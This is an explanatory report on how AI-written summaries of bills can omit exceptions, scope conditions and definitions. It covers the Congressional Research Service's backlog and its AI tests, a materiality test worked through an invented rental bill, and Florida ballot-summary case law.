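# Omissions in AI Summaries of Legislation: What They Change, How to Measure Them and How to Oversee Their Use

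## What bill summaries are for, and how AI came to write them

A bill summary is a short, plain-language account of what a proposed law would do. Legislators use summaries to decide which bills need their attention, their staff use them to prepare briefings, and lobbyists, journalists and the public use them to follow bills that few of them will read. People wrote these summaries for most of the past century, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write many of them too. Some of the models' errors, such as a reference to a law that does not exist, are easy to recognise once found. Omissions are harder to see, because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

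A bill is a proposal for a law that a member puts before a legislature. In the US Congress, it becomes a statute, a law in force, once both chambers pass the same text and, usually, the president signs it. Most bills never become law. According to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), members introduced 5,069 bills between January and August 2026, and 34 public bills became law in the same months.

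Many bills change the wording of an existing statute. One House bill that the tracking service LegiScan listed in November 2026 would amend the Indian Health Care Improvement Act to let people who took Indian Health Service scholarships or loans meet their service obligation through half-time clinical practice. To understand that change, a reader needs the Act as well as the bill. Provisions that the bill does not change may specify who owes the service, for how long, and what happens to someone who fails to complete it. Much of a summary's value comes from combining information from both texts.

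### The Congressional Research Service and its backlog

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research body within the Library of Congress, writes the official summaries of bills in Congress. It has done so since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring 2023 Program* (2023). In the Library's *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section* (2024), Perkins said that analysts work out what a bill does and describe "the major points in plain English". They write for Congress, its staff and anyone who looks up the bill on Congress.gov.

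An official summary covers only "the major points", so it leaves things out on purpose. An archived page from THOMAS, the Library of Congress's legislative website before Congress.gov, described the practice at the time. When a member introduced a bill, an analyst summarised its most significant provisions in an abstract of about 250 words or fewer. If a committee reported the bill or a chamber passed it, analysts wrote a fuller digest that covered its effect on existing programmes and current law. They wrote another after each further major action and a last one on enactment. Each summary carried the date and version of the text it described. These labels matter because a summary that fits the bill as introduced may be wrong about the bill as passed.

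CRS cannot keep up with the volume. By June 2026, members had introduced more than 15,000 bills in the current Congress, which began in January 2025, according to the legislative news service Legis1 (2026). CRS published 5,407 bill summaries in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). At that rate, CRS would publish fewer than 11,000 summaries in two years, covering even fewer bills if some had more than one summary.

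The team is small, with roughly 12 analysts according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026), an account of a House hearing on 25 June 2026. An AI system wrote that account, which carries a warning about mistakes, so its figures need to be confirmed. If the number is right, each analyst produces about 450 summaries a year. Noveck (2025) said in written testimony to Congress that in-house expertise at CRS and two other support agencies, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office, had fallen 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

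CRS manages its workload by first summarizing the bills that are going to the floor, where the full chamber debates and votes on them. Its director, Karen Donfried, described this ordering at the June hearing, in an exchange reproduced in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. According to the Citizen Portal account, CRS covers about 97 percent of floor bills, typically about 24 hours before floor action. The shortfall is therefore mostly in bills that never reach the floor, and Donfried said her analysts need help with those, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Someone who looks up one of those bills may find no official summary, and so have no official version to compare an AI summary with.

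The backlog also drew CRS itself to AI. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that the service was developing five generative models to help with a "huge backlog", as Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported. Newlen hoped that staff could then spend more time on analysis. Two years later analysts were still writing the summaries, since fewer than 3 percent of the AI results CRS had tested met its standards. The plans have grown anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) covered a request for $5.4 million to build an AI platform for the whole Library of Congress. The Library assigns $1.6 million of that, with five staff, to CRS. Donfried would first use a tool to pick out the bills headed for the floor, so that analysts know where to start.

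### How a language model produces a summary

A user, or a program acting for one, gives the model the text of the bill and an instruction, such as to summarise it in 200 words for a general reader. Software splits this input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The probabilities reflect the model's training, first on very large amounts of text and then on examples and ratings that favour answers people find helpful. This procedure doesn't include a check of the summary against a list of the bill's provisions. An exception in section 14, for example, affects the summary only as far as the calculation happens to give it weight, and a tight word limit makes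 it less likely to be included. Some models produce working notes before the answer, and some programs summarise a long bill in parts and then merge the results. Either step can make the exception more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. Amending bills are harder to summarise because the input may not include the statute being changed. The model then has only what its training retained of that statute, possibly in an outdated version.

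### Support and coverage

People who evaluate summaries often ask whether a summary is "faithful" to its source. The word covers two separate properties. Support is the share of the summary's statements that the source text bears out. Coverage is the share of the source's content that the summary conveys. To measure coverage, somebody first has to break the bill into legal elements, meaning separately checkable pieces of its content such as a duty, a right, a penalty or a date. The result is the element list, which serves as the answer key:

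- support = statements in the summary that the bill bears out ÷ all statements in the summary
- coverage = elements that the summary conveys ÷ all elements on the list

Coverage can also be weighted, so that a missing penalty costs more than a missing reporting date.

Suppose a bill caps late fees on residential rent at $50, lets tenants sue for three times any overcharge, exempts landlords who own fewer than ten homes, and applies only to leases signed after 1 January 2027. A summary that mentions only the first two provisions scores two out of two on support, because the bill contains both, but two out of four on coverage. A tenant with a new lease, whose landlord owns four homes and has charged an $80 late fee, would wrongly conclude from this summary that the bill allows them to sue.

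In that tenant's case, the summary omits an exception, a provision that exempts some cases from a rule that would otherwise cover them. The lease date is a scope condition, a requirement that must be met before the rule applies. Leaving out either one is a material omission, meaning one that would lead some reader to a wrong answer about whom the law binds, what it requires or allows, or what the consequences are.

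The two measures have different denominators, which makes a large difference in practice. Someone checking support starts from the summary and looks up each sentence in the bill. They will catch an invented penalty but miss the omitted small-landlord exemption, because no sentence in the summary mentions it. To find the omission, they have to start by reading the bill, which the summary was meant to spare them.

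### Who uses AI summaries now

Both chambers of Congress have cleared members and staff to use Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also cleared Claude, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in the summer of 2025, and offices could sign up for them from January 2026. Roughly half are in use, and House officials have extended the deal. The chambers have rules on chatbot use, but most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know them. Staff also use chatbots for speeches, press releases, constituent mail and hearing questions, so the number of licences does not measure how many bill summaries they produce this way.

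Some offices have gone further and built their own software. The team of Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, made an AI tool that summarises introduced bills, outlines parliamentary considerations, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement. Bryan Steil, the chairman of the Committee on House Administration, cited it at the June hearing as an example of responsible adoption and said an analysis costs less than a dollar. That price explains the tool's appeal but doesn't show how accurate it is. The CRS backlog is also in summaries of introduced bills. Because the tool gives strategy advice alongside its summary, an exception missing from the summary could distort the advice too.

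State legislators often have less help than members of Congress. South Dakota's have no full-time staff, and one of its senators, Amber Hulse, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*, interviewed several of her colleagues after the 2026 session. Representative Al Novstrup had read parts of a Gemini summary of search results aloud on the House floor to support a bill on access to ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine. Hulse had used AI summaries to find out, in two days, how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. Both legislators were researching a subject rather than condensing a bill, but they depended on summaries in a similar way.

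Another South Dakota representative, Kent Roe, runs all his bill drafts through the chatbot Grok. He tests it by asking the same question ten times, and if nine of the answers are very similar, he considers the tool to be doing its job. This test can expose unstable answers and would probably catch a fabrication that varies from run to run. It is a poor guard against omissions, because ten summaries that all leave out the same exemption can still pass.

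John McCullough, who heads the state's Legislative Research Council, asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative question, and its answer cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he objected, the chatbot attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either. McCullough could establish that the law was fictitious because he had a citation to look up. The council, which reviews every proposal before it joins the session's list of bills, has no formal policy on generative AI, according to Hult.

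Commercial tracking services now show AI summaries to readers who never asked a chatbot for one. Politico Pro, a subscription service for policy professionals, announced them in January 2024. CRS reviewed some examples, and Newlen said they "did not pass the test", FedScoop reported. LexisNexis states that its State Net service generates an AI summary for every qualifying version of a bill loaded after 16 December 2025. To qualify, a text must have between 1,500 and 500,000 characters, which the company says covers more than 95 percent of the bills in the service. State Net excludes budget bills and resolutions, and it gives bills above the upper limit, roughly 80,000 words, its traditional summary instead.

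The company describes the summaries as "grounded entirely in the official legislative and regulatory text" and says each "may include" penalties, compliance requirements and affected parties, among other things. Grounding means that the official text supports what a summary says, but a grounded summary can still leave out an exception in that text.

### The "Claude responded" amendment

In June 2026 an AI summary entered the public record of Congress with evidence of its origin still attached. It appeared during work on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, to which members file hundreds of amendments. The House Rules Committee publishes short descriptions of these amendments, but CRS does not write them. Each sponsor's office supplies the account of its own proposal, and the committee labelled the descriptions for the previous year's bill "summaries derived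 from information provided by sponsors".

The office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment on the Defense Department's activities at the southwest border. The summary began with a note that the text was identical to an earlier bill. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* shows that this was followed by a clock time, four question marks, the words "Claude responded:" and then the description. A staffer had pasted in the chatbot's entire answer. A Washington Post reporter posted a screenshot on 24 June, and the line no longer appears in the record, according to The Advocate (2026).

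Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling* reports that Luna's explanation changed. She first said staff had used AI to correct a draft and had not edited the result, then that they had used it to check the spelling and grammar of the summary, not the amendment, and finally that the screenshot showed "an AI summary of the bill that's also used for spellcheck". She maintained that AI never drafts House legislation. *Incident 1641* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also records that the office used Claude for the summary and not for the amendment. Luna later defended the staffer to The Washington Post, saying there was "nothing illegal about him doing a summary". The Post adds that House rules did not forbid it either.

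Whichever explanation is right, the text went from a chatbot into a congressional record without anyone removing obviously stray text near the start. That is good evidence that nobody checked this summary carefully. Luna's remark that "most staff use it" suggests that other offices also relied on AI, though it can't establish how many. None of the coverage reported that the summary misdescribed the amendment or left out anything of legal importance, so the case is not evidence that the summary was wrong. People noticed it because of a timestamp and two stray words. If the staffer had deleted those and the summary had left out an exception, the entry would have looked like any other.

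## Deciding which omissions change what a law means

A summary of a long bill omits most of it, so anyone checking the summary needs a way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified sentences keep their legal meaning, counts an omission when the simplified version lacks "essential facts" from the original. Its example is a clause that sets a maximum coverage amount. That amount is essential because it affects how much some claimants receive. The same reasoning works for a whole bill, but applying it requires knowing how the parts of a legal rule combine to decide a case.

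### The parts of a rule

Attorneys who draft bills for members of the US House usually start with a general rule that states "the main message", according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). Exceptions come next, followed by special rules for people to whom the message applies differently, then definitions and the effective date. A reader who stops after the general rule therefore misses the limits on the duty it creates.

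Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, wrote out this structure for much of a UK statute of 1981. They used the logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. Exceptions became conditions with a "not" in front. Section 11 of the Act, for example, made certain people British citizens on the day the Act took effect, "subject to subsection (2)". Subsection (2) shut some of them out "unless" a further condition held. Most legal rules fit the same pattern:

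- A rule covers a case if the case fits the rule's definitions, meets all its scope conditions and falls within no exception.
- A case falls within an exception if it meets the exception's own conditions and falls within no exception to that exception.

Exceptions can themselves have exceptions, as in an example from US tax law in Lawsky's *A Logic for Statutes* (2017). Inari's *Default logic* condenses the example to three rules. The first makes interest payments deductible, the second excludes personal interest, and the third allows the deduction for personal interest on a loan to buy a home, for up to $1 million of debt (the figure in the 2017 essay). Lawsky calls conclusions from such rules defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but gives up that conclusion on learning that Tweety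 is a penguin.

Rules that conflict like this need an order of priority. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review Roundup*, lists some of the conventions lawyers use: exceptions override general provisions, specific rules override general ones, and later statutes amend earlier ones.

### An invented rental bill

The following state bill is invented. It has ten elements:

1. Operators must register with their city before advertising a rental.
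2. "Rental" means letting a dwelling for a stay of under 30 consecutive nights.
3. "Dwelling" excludes a room in the operator's own home.
4. Operators who let for 14 nights or fewer a year are exempt.
5. That exemption is not open to anyone who lets more than one dwelling.
6. The bill covers only cities with more than 50,000 residents.
7. Only knowing violations lead to a fine.
8. The fine is $500 a day.
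9. The bill takes effect on 1 January 2028.
10. The state housing agency publishes a yearly report on registrations.

Nine of these combine into three rules:

- An operator must register (1) before advertising a rental (2) of a dwelling (3) in a city with more than 50,000 residents (6), from 1 January 2028 (9), unless exempt.
- An operator is exempt if they let for 14 nights or fewer a year (4) and let only one dwelling (5).
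- An operator owes $500 a day (8) if they had to register, advertised without doing so and acted knowingly (7).

Element 10 does not belong in these rules because it gives the agency a task and does not affect who must register or pay.

### Which way the reader errs

If a summary omits the city threshold, an owner in a town of 20,000 people will think they have to register when they don't. If it omits the 14-night exemption, someone who lets a flat for ten nights a year will make the same mistake. Both elements narrow the duty, so without them it looks wider than it is.

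Element 5 narrows the exemption instead, so omitting it makes the duty look smaller. If a summary includes element 4 but not element 5, an owner who lets two flats for six nights each would conclude that they are exempt. They could then owe $500 a day, at least if "knowing" means knowing what one did rather than knowing the law.

A summary that omits both the exemption and its limit gives the owner of two flats the right answer. Adding the exemption without its limit corrects the answer for people with one flat but makes it wrong for the owner of two. The longer summary covers more of the law, but it may do more harm, because a daily fine is worse than a needless registration. A summary that includes an exception should also include its limits.

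Omitting a definition can make a law seem broader or narrower than it is. "Dwelling" is narrower here than in everyday use, so without element 3 people who let a spare room would think the bill covers them. Other definitions are wider. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) examined the American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill in which to "collect" data includes buying it or receiving it by any means. Without that definition, a reader could easily assume that a company that buys its data collects nothing. The bill defines 60 terms, and 19 of the other definitions use the word "collect", so a reader who misunderstood it would misunderstand those definitions too.

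Omitting a definition seems most dangerous when a law gives an ordinary word a special meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on a definition in the source. Some questions used made-up business vocabularies. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44 percent of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25 percent for invented words and 15 percent for words in their usual sense. GPT-6-astra made fewer errors but followed the same pattern, with rates of 37, 13 and 4 percent. These results are consistent with the models falling back on a word's usual meaning when its definition is missing.

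One of their questions came from a real distribution contract that defined "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The question was whether the distributor had to report a confusingly similar name that was not on the list, and GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when it had the definition. These readers were models, and a model drafted the answer keys, so the percentages do not carry over to people. But a person who reads "dwelling" in a summary also has no obvious reason to look for a special meaning.

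When a rule grants a benefit, a missing limit makes the reader expect too much. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people exclude from their taxable income the profit on selling their main home, if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) used the section to test a programming language for law. Subsection (a) states the exclusion with no upper limit. Subsection (b) caps it at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and denies the exclusion to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. A single person with a $400,000 profit who knows only subsection (a) expects to pay no tax on it. In fact $150,000 is taxable, or the full $400,000 if they used the exclusion on another home 18 months earlier.

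### When an omission is also a misstatement

The summary sentence "Operators must register before advertising a rental" could be a generalization that allows exceptions, like "birds fly," or it could mean that every operator must register, which is false because the bill exempts some. People checking their own position will probably read it the second way, since the summary gives them no reason to think they might be exempt.

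Sergot and colleagues built a similar inference into their program. If the program could not show that someone fell within an exception, it treated the exception as not applying to them. This inference is reasonable for a reader who has the complete list of exceptions, but a reader of the summary is likely to make it from an incomplete list.

Statutes contain unqualified sentences too. *Towards Formalizing Statute Law as Default Logic through Automatic Semantic Parsing* (Pertierra, Lawsky and colleagues) quotes the general rule on interest in section 163(a) of the tax code: "There shall be allowed as a deduction all interest paid or accrued". Subsection (h) then denies the deduction for personal interest, with exceptions such as interest on home loans. A summary could copy subsection (a) word for word, so that a checker would find the sentence in the statute, and still mislead someone about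 the interest on their credit card.

A strict checker should therefore count a statement as supported only if it holds for every case it appears to cover. Missing exceptions, scope conditions and narrowing definitions then count as errors of support as well as gaps in coverage, provided the checker has read the whole bill. Leaving out a separate provision, such as the fine or the yearly report, still counts only as a gap in coverage.

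*Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025) makes a similar distinction, classing a dropped exception clause as overstatement and a missing detail as omission. Dewri gave GPT-4o (now outdated) the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineering association, and asked whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The answer began with "Yes" and explained how to apply, but did not mention the exceptions to the right to erasure. The exceptions appeared only when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the prompt.

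*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean judicial tasks, found the same kind of failure with court judgments and calls it "directionally correct, materially incomplete". In its example, the answer reached the right conclusion about a Supreme Court judgment but left out material that the legal result depended on. Readers without the judgment would have had little sign that anything was missing.

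### A test for material omissions

An omission is material if someone can name a realistic case in which the summary leads to a different answer than the full bill, and adding the missing element would correct that answer. To apply the test, a grader describes a person who meets every other part of the rule, so that only the missing element can change the result. The grader then answers a practical question, such as whether this person must register, once from the bill and once from the summary. The case has to be one that users of the summary could plausibly encounter, because a grader could contrive a case in which almost any element matters.

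Naming a case lets other people check it. General judgments about equivalence are harder to get. Most annotators in the *JUDGEBERT* study were reluctant to state that two sentences were equivalent, which is partly why the study used a less assertive scale.

The table applies the test to the rental bill. Unless otherwise noted, the operator in each case lets one flat for short stays totalling 60 nights a year, in a city of 200,000 people in 2028.

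| Missing element | Test case | Answer from the full bill | Answer from the summary | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty to register | The standard case | Must register | No duty | Critical |
| 2. "Rental" | Lets the flat on a one-year lease | Need not register | Must register | Critical |
| 3. "Dwelling" | Lets a spare room at home instead | Need not register | Must register | Critical |
| 4. 14-night exemption | Lets the flat for 10 nights a year | Need not register | Must register | Critical |
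| 5. Limit on the exemption | Lets two flats for six nights each | Must register | Need not register, if the summary includes element 4 | Critical |
| 6. City size | The flat is in a town of 20,000 | Need not register | Must register | Critical |
| 7. Knowing violations | An agent advertises too early, without the owner's knowledge | No fine | $500 a day | Important |
| 8. Fine | Knowingly advertises unregistered for 30 days | Owes $15,000 | No fine, or an unknown amount | Critical |
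| 9. Start date | Advertises in June 2027 | Need not register yet | Must register already | Important |
| 10. Yearly report | None for an operator | – | – | Minor |

A critical element is one whose omission misleads a large group or leaves someone unaware of a penalty. Omitting an important element changes fewer answers or does less harm. Both kinds of omission are material. Element 7 is important rather than critical because it affects few people and does not change who must register. Omitting the start date misleads more people, but at worst they register early, and the mistake disappears once the bill takes effect. Another grader could reasonably rate the date higher, especially if cities could not accept registrations before 2028.

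A short summary for operators can leave out element 10 and shorten some of the others. "Short-term rentals" conveys most of element 2, although someone who lets for 28 or 35 nights would have to look up the limit. "From 2028" is enough for the start date. Findings and statements of purpose can usually be omitted too. The House drafters consider findings generally unnecessary and discourage purpose statements that only repeat what a bill covers.

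If space runs out, it is better to leave a gap that readers can notice. Readers who see "Violations carry a fine" can tell that the amount is missing, whereas readers of a summary that doesn't mention a penalty may think there is none.

The test depends on knowing the exceptions, and a bill may not contain them all. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that nobody can list every exception to a legal rule. A grader can work only from the exceptions in the bill and in related law. The result of a case may also depend on who has to raise an exception. In New York criminal law, prosecutors must rule out an "exception", but a "proviso" is a defence, according to a ruling in the New York Appellate Digest. A summary that uses "exemption" for both omits this difference.

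### Real laws in which a definition decides who is covered

No short summary can include every definition in a large statute. Pertierra and colleagues searched the US tax code for the standard phrases that introduce definitions and found 4,710 matches. A summary writer has to find the few definitions that determine the outcome of real cases.

Under section 1 of the British Nationality Act, as Parliament passed it in 1981, a child born in the UK became a citizen at birth if the "father or mother" was a citizen or settled there. Section 50(9) made a man the "father" only of his legitimate children. Suppose a child was born in London in 1984 to an unmarried British man and a woman who was neither a citizen nor settled in the UK. A summary of section 1 alone would suggest that the child was British at birth, but under section 50(9) the man did not count as the father. Under section 47, the parents'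 later marriage could make the child legitimate. Sergot and colleagues at first defined a parent as a mother or a father, and had to revise their rules when they took the later sections into account.

Sometimes the test shows that the law has no settled answer. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a "consumer report" partly as information supplied by a "consumer reporting agency". It defines such an agency partly as a business that assembles information in order to supply "consumer reports". Pham and colleagues explain that data brokers, which trade in personal information, have used these definitions to argue that some of the Act's requirements do not apply to them. A summary that described the Act as covering "companies that sell reports about people" would hide that dispute. The answer key should record the Act's coverage of data brokers as contested.

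### What courts require of ballot summaries

Florida's courts have had to decide when an accurate summary misleads voters. State law requires the summary of a proposed constitutional amendment to state the amendment's "chief purpose" in clear and unambiguous language, normally in no more than 75 words.

In 1982 Florida's constitution barred former legislators and statewide elected officers from lobbying their former body or agency for two years. The legislature proposed an amendment to let them lobby during that period if they disclosed their finances. The ballot summary described a two-year ban on lobbying any state body unless the person filed a disclosure. This accurately described the new wording but did not mention that a stricter ban already existed. A voter who wanted to restrict lobbying might therefore have supported an amendment that relaxed the existing ban. In *Askew v. Firestone*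 (1982), a majority of the Florida Supreme Court removed the measure from the ballot because of this omission.

The materiality test needs an extra step to catch this omission. Under both the amendment and the summary, a former legislator who had filed a disclosure could lobby the legislature six months after leaving. The summary left out that the existing constitution prohibited this. For a bill that changes existing law, graders therefore need to compare the summary with the law both before and after the change. The Florida court noted that the same summary would probably have been acceptable for an entirely new provision.

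The rental bill could raise the same problem. If the state already required every operator to register, the bill would mainly exempt small towns, occasional hosts and people who let spare rooms. A summary that began "operators must register" would suggest that the bill imposed a new duty.

The Florida summary could have included the missing information and stayed well within the word limit. Justice Ehrlich, who agreed with the majority, wrote that it should have mentioned that the amendment "deletes from the Constitution the absolute ban". The full wording Ehrlich suggested would have added 15 words to the 41-word summary.

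Judges considering the same sentence and the same readers disagreed about how much the omission mattered. The trial judge had approved the summary, noting that the amendment also imposed a new disclosure requirement for lobbying other state bodies. Justice Adkins dissented, arguing that financial disclosure was the amendment's chief purpose.

The same court later rejected another summary for a similar reason, according to LexPlug's *Armstrong v. Harris*. Voters would have understood that the amendment promoted their rights by matching state law to US Supreme Court rulings, but it removed an independent state right and left only the federal minimum. The court compared the accuracy requirement to a "truth in packaging" law. Florida courts still rely on the 1982 decision, and Go Syfert's *Askew v. Firestone* lists a 2017 case that quotes it.

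The ballot rule is less demanding than the materiality test because it concerns a measure's chief purpose, and a court may intervene only if the defect is clear and conclusive. A summary of the rental bill that omitted element 5 would probably pass in Florida, even though it would mislead the owner of two flats. When the legislature proposes an amendment, Florida now has a procedure for repairing a bad summary so that the vote can still go ahead. Under The Florida Senate's *Referenda; ballots* (2026), opponents have 30 days to sue. If a court finds every version of the summary defective and no appeal remains, the attorney general normally has ten days to write a new one, which may exceed 75 words.

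### Whose questions count

One objection is that materiality depends on the reader. Wu and Xiao make the related point that the definitions a model needs depend on the gap between its existing knowledge and the document's meaning. Similarly, a housing lawyer may not need to be told that "rental" excludes a one-year lease, but a first-time landlord might. Element 10 is a detail for operators, but it is the only element that gives housing agency staff work to do.

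Even a single reader can ask different questions about the same provision. Inari quotes Lawsky's observation that the "right" answer could be the one most compliant with the law, the advice a lawyer should give a cautious client, or the conclusion a judge would reach. An owner with a borderline case might get a different answer under each of these meanings.

Evaluators should decide what a summary is for before they grade it. If operators will use it to decide whether to register, the test cases should cover what the law requires of operators. If legislators will use it to decide how to vote, the cases should also cover how the bill changes current law and who gains or loses. Grades can then differ between uses without being arbitrary.

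This works less well for summaries that have many kinds of readers, such as those from CRS and the commercial trackers. Their writers can draw test cases from each main group of readers, or state which use the summary is meant for. Neither step removes all disagreement. The judges in *Askew* knew that the readers were voters deciding how to vote, but still disagreed about what they needed to be told. Anyone who scores summaries therefore also has to measure how often the graders agree.

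## What tests of AI summaries of bills have found

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has tested AI on writing bill summaries, a job its own analysts do. Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, told a Senate subcommittee in May that CRS and LC Labs, an experimental group within the Library of Congress, had tried six language models. CRS and LC Labs judged less than 3 percent of 3,000 AI summaries acceptable. This is strong evidence against publishing those models' summaries unedited, but much weaker evidence about omissions, because the public accounts do not break the failures down by type.

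### How CRS ran its test

The work began as a smaller LC Labs experiment to generate summaries from bill data, which the Committee on House Administration listed in an early update on AI in Congress. Newlen described CRS's plans to a House panel in March 2024 and said the models would have to meet "a whole set of criteria", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

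According to FedScoop, CRS director Karen Donfried told the House hearing on 25 June 2026 that the test had covered six models and about 1,000 bills over two years. She said CRS had judged the results on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

Fewer than 90 of the 3,000 summaries passed, and the sample is too large for chance alone to explain such a poor result. The six models produced an average of about three summaries per bill, so some models probably summarised only part of the set. If some got longer or harder bills than others, comparing their pass rates could be misleading.

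Neither Newlen's written testimony nor the coverage of Donfried's hearing named the models. Both also left out the instructions the models received, how CRS chose the bills, and whether the models could see the statutes that the bills would amend. Without those statutes, a model could fail on an amending bill even if it read the bill itself well.

### What a 3 percent pass rate can hide

A low pass rate on four standards combined does not show how the summaries did on each one. If a summary had a 41 percent chance of meeting each standard, independently of the others, it would meet all four just under 3 percent of the time. The combined rate could be about the same if nearly all the summaries were accurate, relevant and objective but only 3 percent were coherent enough. The first set of summaries would need improvement on all four standards, and the second mainly on coherence.

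The models' pass rates could also have differed widely, which the combined figure doesn't show. If each of the six had written 500 summaries and every acceptable one had come from the same model, that model could have had a pass rate of almost 18 percent and the others zero. Even then, analysts would have had to reject more than four in five of its summaries. According to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026), Newlen described the results in March 2026 as "some models successful, some not", which is consistent with a wide difference but doesn't establish one.

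None of the four standards is called completeness, though graders could still have penalised omissions under one of them. They could treat the rental bill's missing 14-night exemption as an inaccuracy, but the missing fine is harder to place. One grader might mark the summary down for relevance because a relevant summary should include the most important provisions. Another might use "relevance" only to penalise unnecessary material. Without the grading instructions, nobody outside CRS can tell how its graders interpreted relevance.

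Some summaries may have failed for reasons that had little to do with legal meaning. CRS publishes summaries under its own name and in a consistent, neutral style, so it has good reason to reject one that gets the law right but is too long, puts provisions in an unhelpful order or repeats a sponsor's favourable description of the bill. The same faults may be harmless to a staff member who only wants to know whether a bill affects small landlords.

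The pass rate is also a poor measure of how useful the summaries were as drafts. An analyst might fix one failed summary in a minute by adding a missing date, but need to reread a 200-page bill to fix another. A study of editing time could distinguish the two, if it also checked the edited summaries for errors the analysts had missed. The public accounts also include no comparison with human drafts. CRS could make one by mixing analysts' first drafts with the AI summaries and having graders score them without knowing which were which. The human drafts would presumably do far better, but some would fail too, and the gap would show how demanding the standards were.

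The age of the models is another limit. After the test, CRS wrote a detailed plan between October 2025 and March 2026 for using AI in separate parts of the work. Most of the testing therefore probably took place before then, and no model released after Newlen's testimony in May could have contributed to the result. The two-year test may also have combined models of very different ability. Newer models might do much better, but their improvement on other tasks can't show by how much, especially when the reasons for the original failures are unknown.

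When a representative asked about using AI to answer constituents, Donfried said she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis", according to the Committee on House Administration. That position is reasonable for an agency whose readers rely on its reputation, but she was generalizing from a test of bill summaries. A model could do better or worse at other tasks, such as explaining who qualifies for a veterans' benefit.

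In fiscal 2025, CRS deployed an AI tool that summarises public comments on proposed regulations and analyses their sentiment, according to the Library of Congress. Omissions are often less serious there than in a bill summary, where leaving out one exception can reverse the bill's apparent effect on everyone the exception protects. Someone reading a summary of 10,000 comments mainly wants to know what the commenters supported or opposed, and one missing comment seldom changes that.

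### What CRS plans to do in fiscal 2027

After the test, CRS stopped trying to get a finished summary from a model in one step. Donfried told the House committee that CRS had broken the work into the separate tasks analysts perform. Its first proposed use, picking out bills headed for the floor, doesn't require a model to summarise. A mistake in that task could delay a summary but would not put a false account of the law on Congress.gov.

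Newlen said the plan includes estimates of costs and efficiency gains. He also warned that it would very likely become obsolete if CRS could not start in fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027. If models are changing fast enough to make a plan obsolete within a year, the test's pass rate, which came from older models, needs updating at least as often.

CRS and the Library's technology office also plan to compare five AI tools during the year: ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Legis1 reported that the evaluation would last 12 months. If it takes the whole fiscal year, full results will not be available before autumn 2027. Congressional staff already use versions of most of these products, so the results could be more useful to them than another test of unnamed models. But neither Legis1 nor FedScoop reported that the comparison would include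 bill summaries, and CRS might test the tools on research questions or other work instead.

A comparison of products is harder to interpret than one of fixed models, because a company can change the model behind its chatbot during the year or give subscribers a different one from free users. Some products also search the web. That could help with an amending bill if the search finds the current statute, but it could also turn up a sponsor's press release that describes only the bill's benefits. For each summary, CRS would need to record the date, the product settings and any outside pages the tool used. Otherwise a reader in late 2027 couldn't tell whether the "Claude" or "Copilot" in the results resembled the product then on sale.

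The Library's larger proposal is to train models on legislative data. Of the $1.6 million it requested for CRS, $1.21 million would pay for five data scientists, $300,000 for AI software, $100,000 for cloud hosting and the remaining $12,000 for staff training. FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform* reports that Newlen told senators the Library had hit a "roadblock" because it lacked a secure platform.

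Security matters for the confidential questions that members send to CRS, but it is less obviously the obstacle to summarising introduced bills, which are public. Training could help more directly. A model could learn CRS's style and usual choice of provisions from the agency's thousands of past summaries, which could raise the pass rate quickly if the tested models failed mainly on style. But official summaries cover only a bill's major points, so a model trained to imitate them would learn their omissions too. It might write more like CRS without becoming more reliable for someone who needs every exception.

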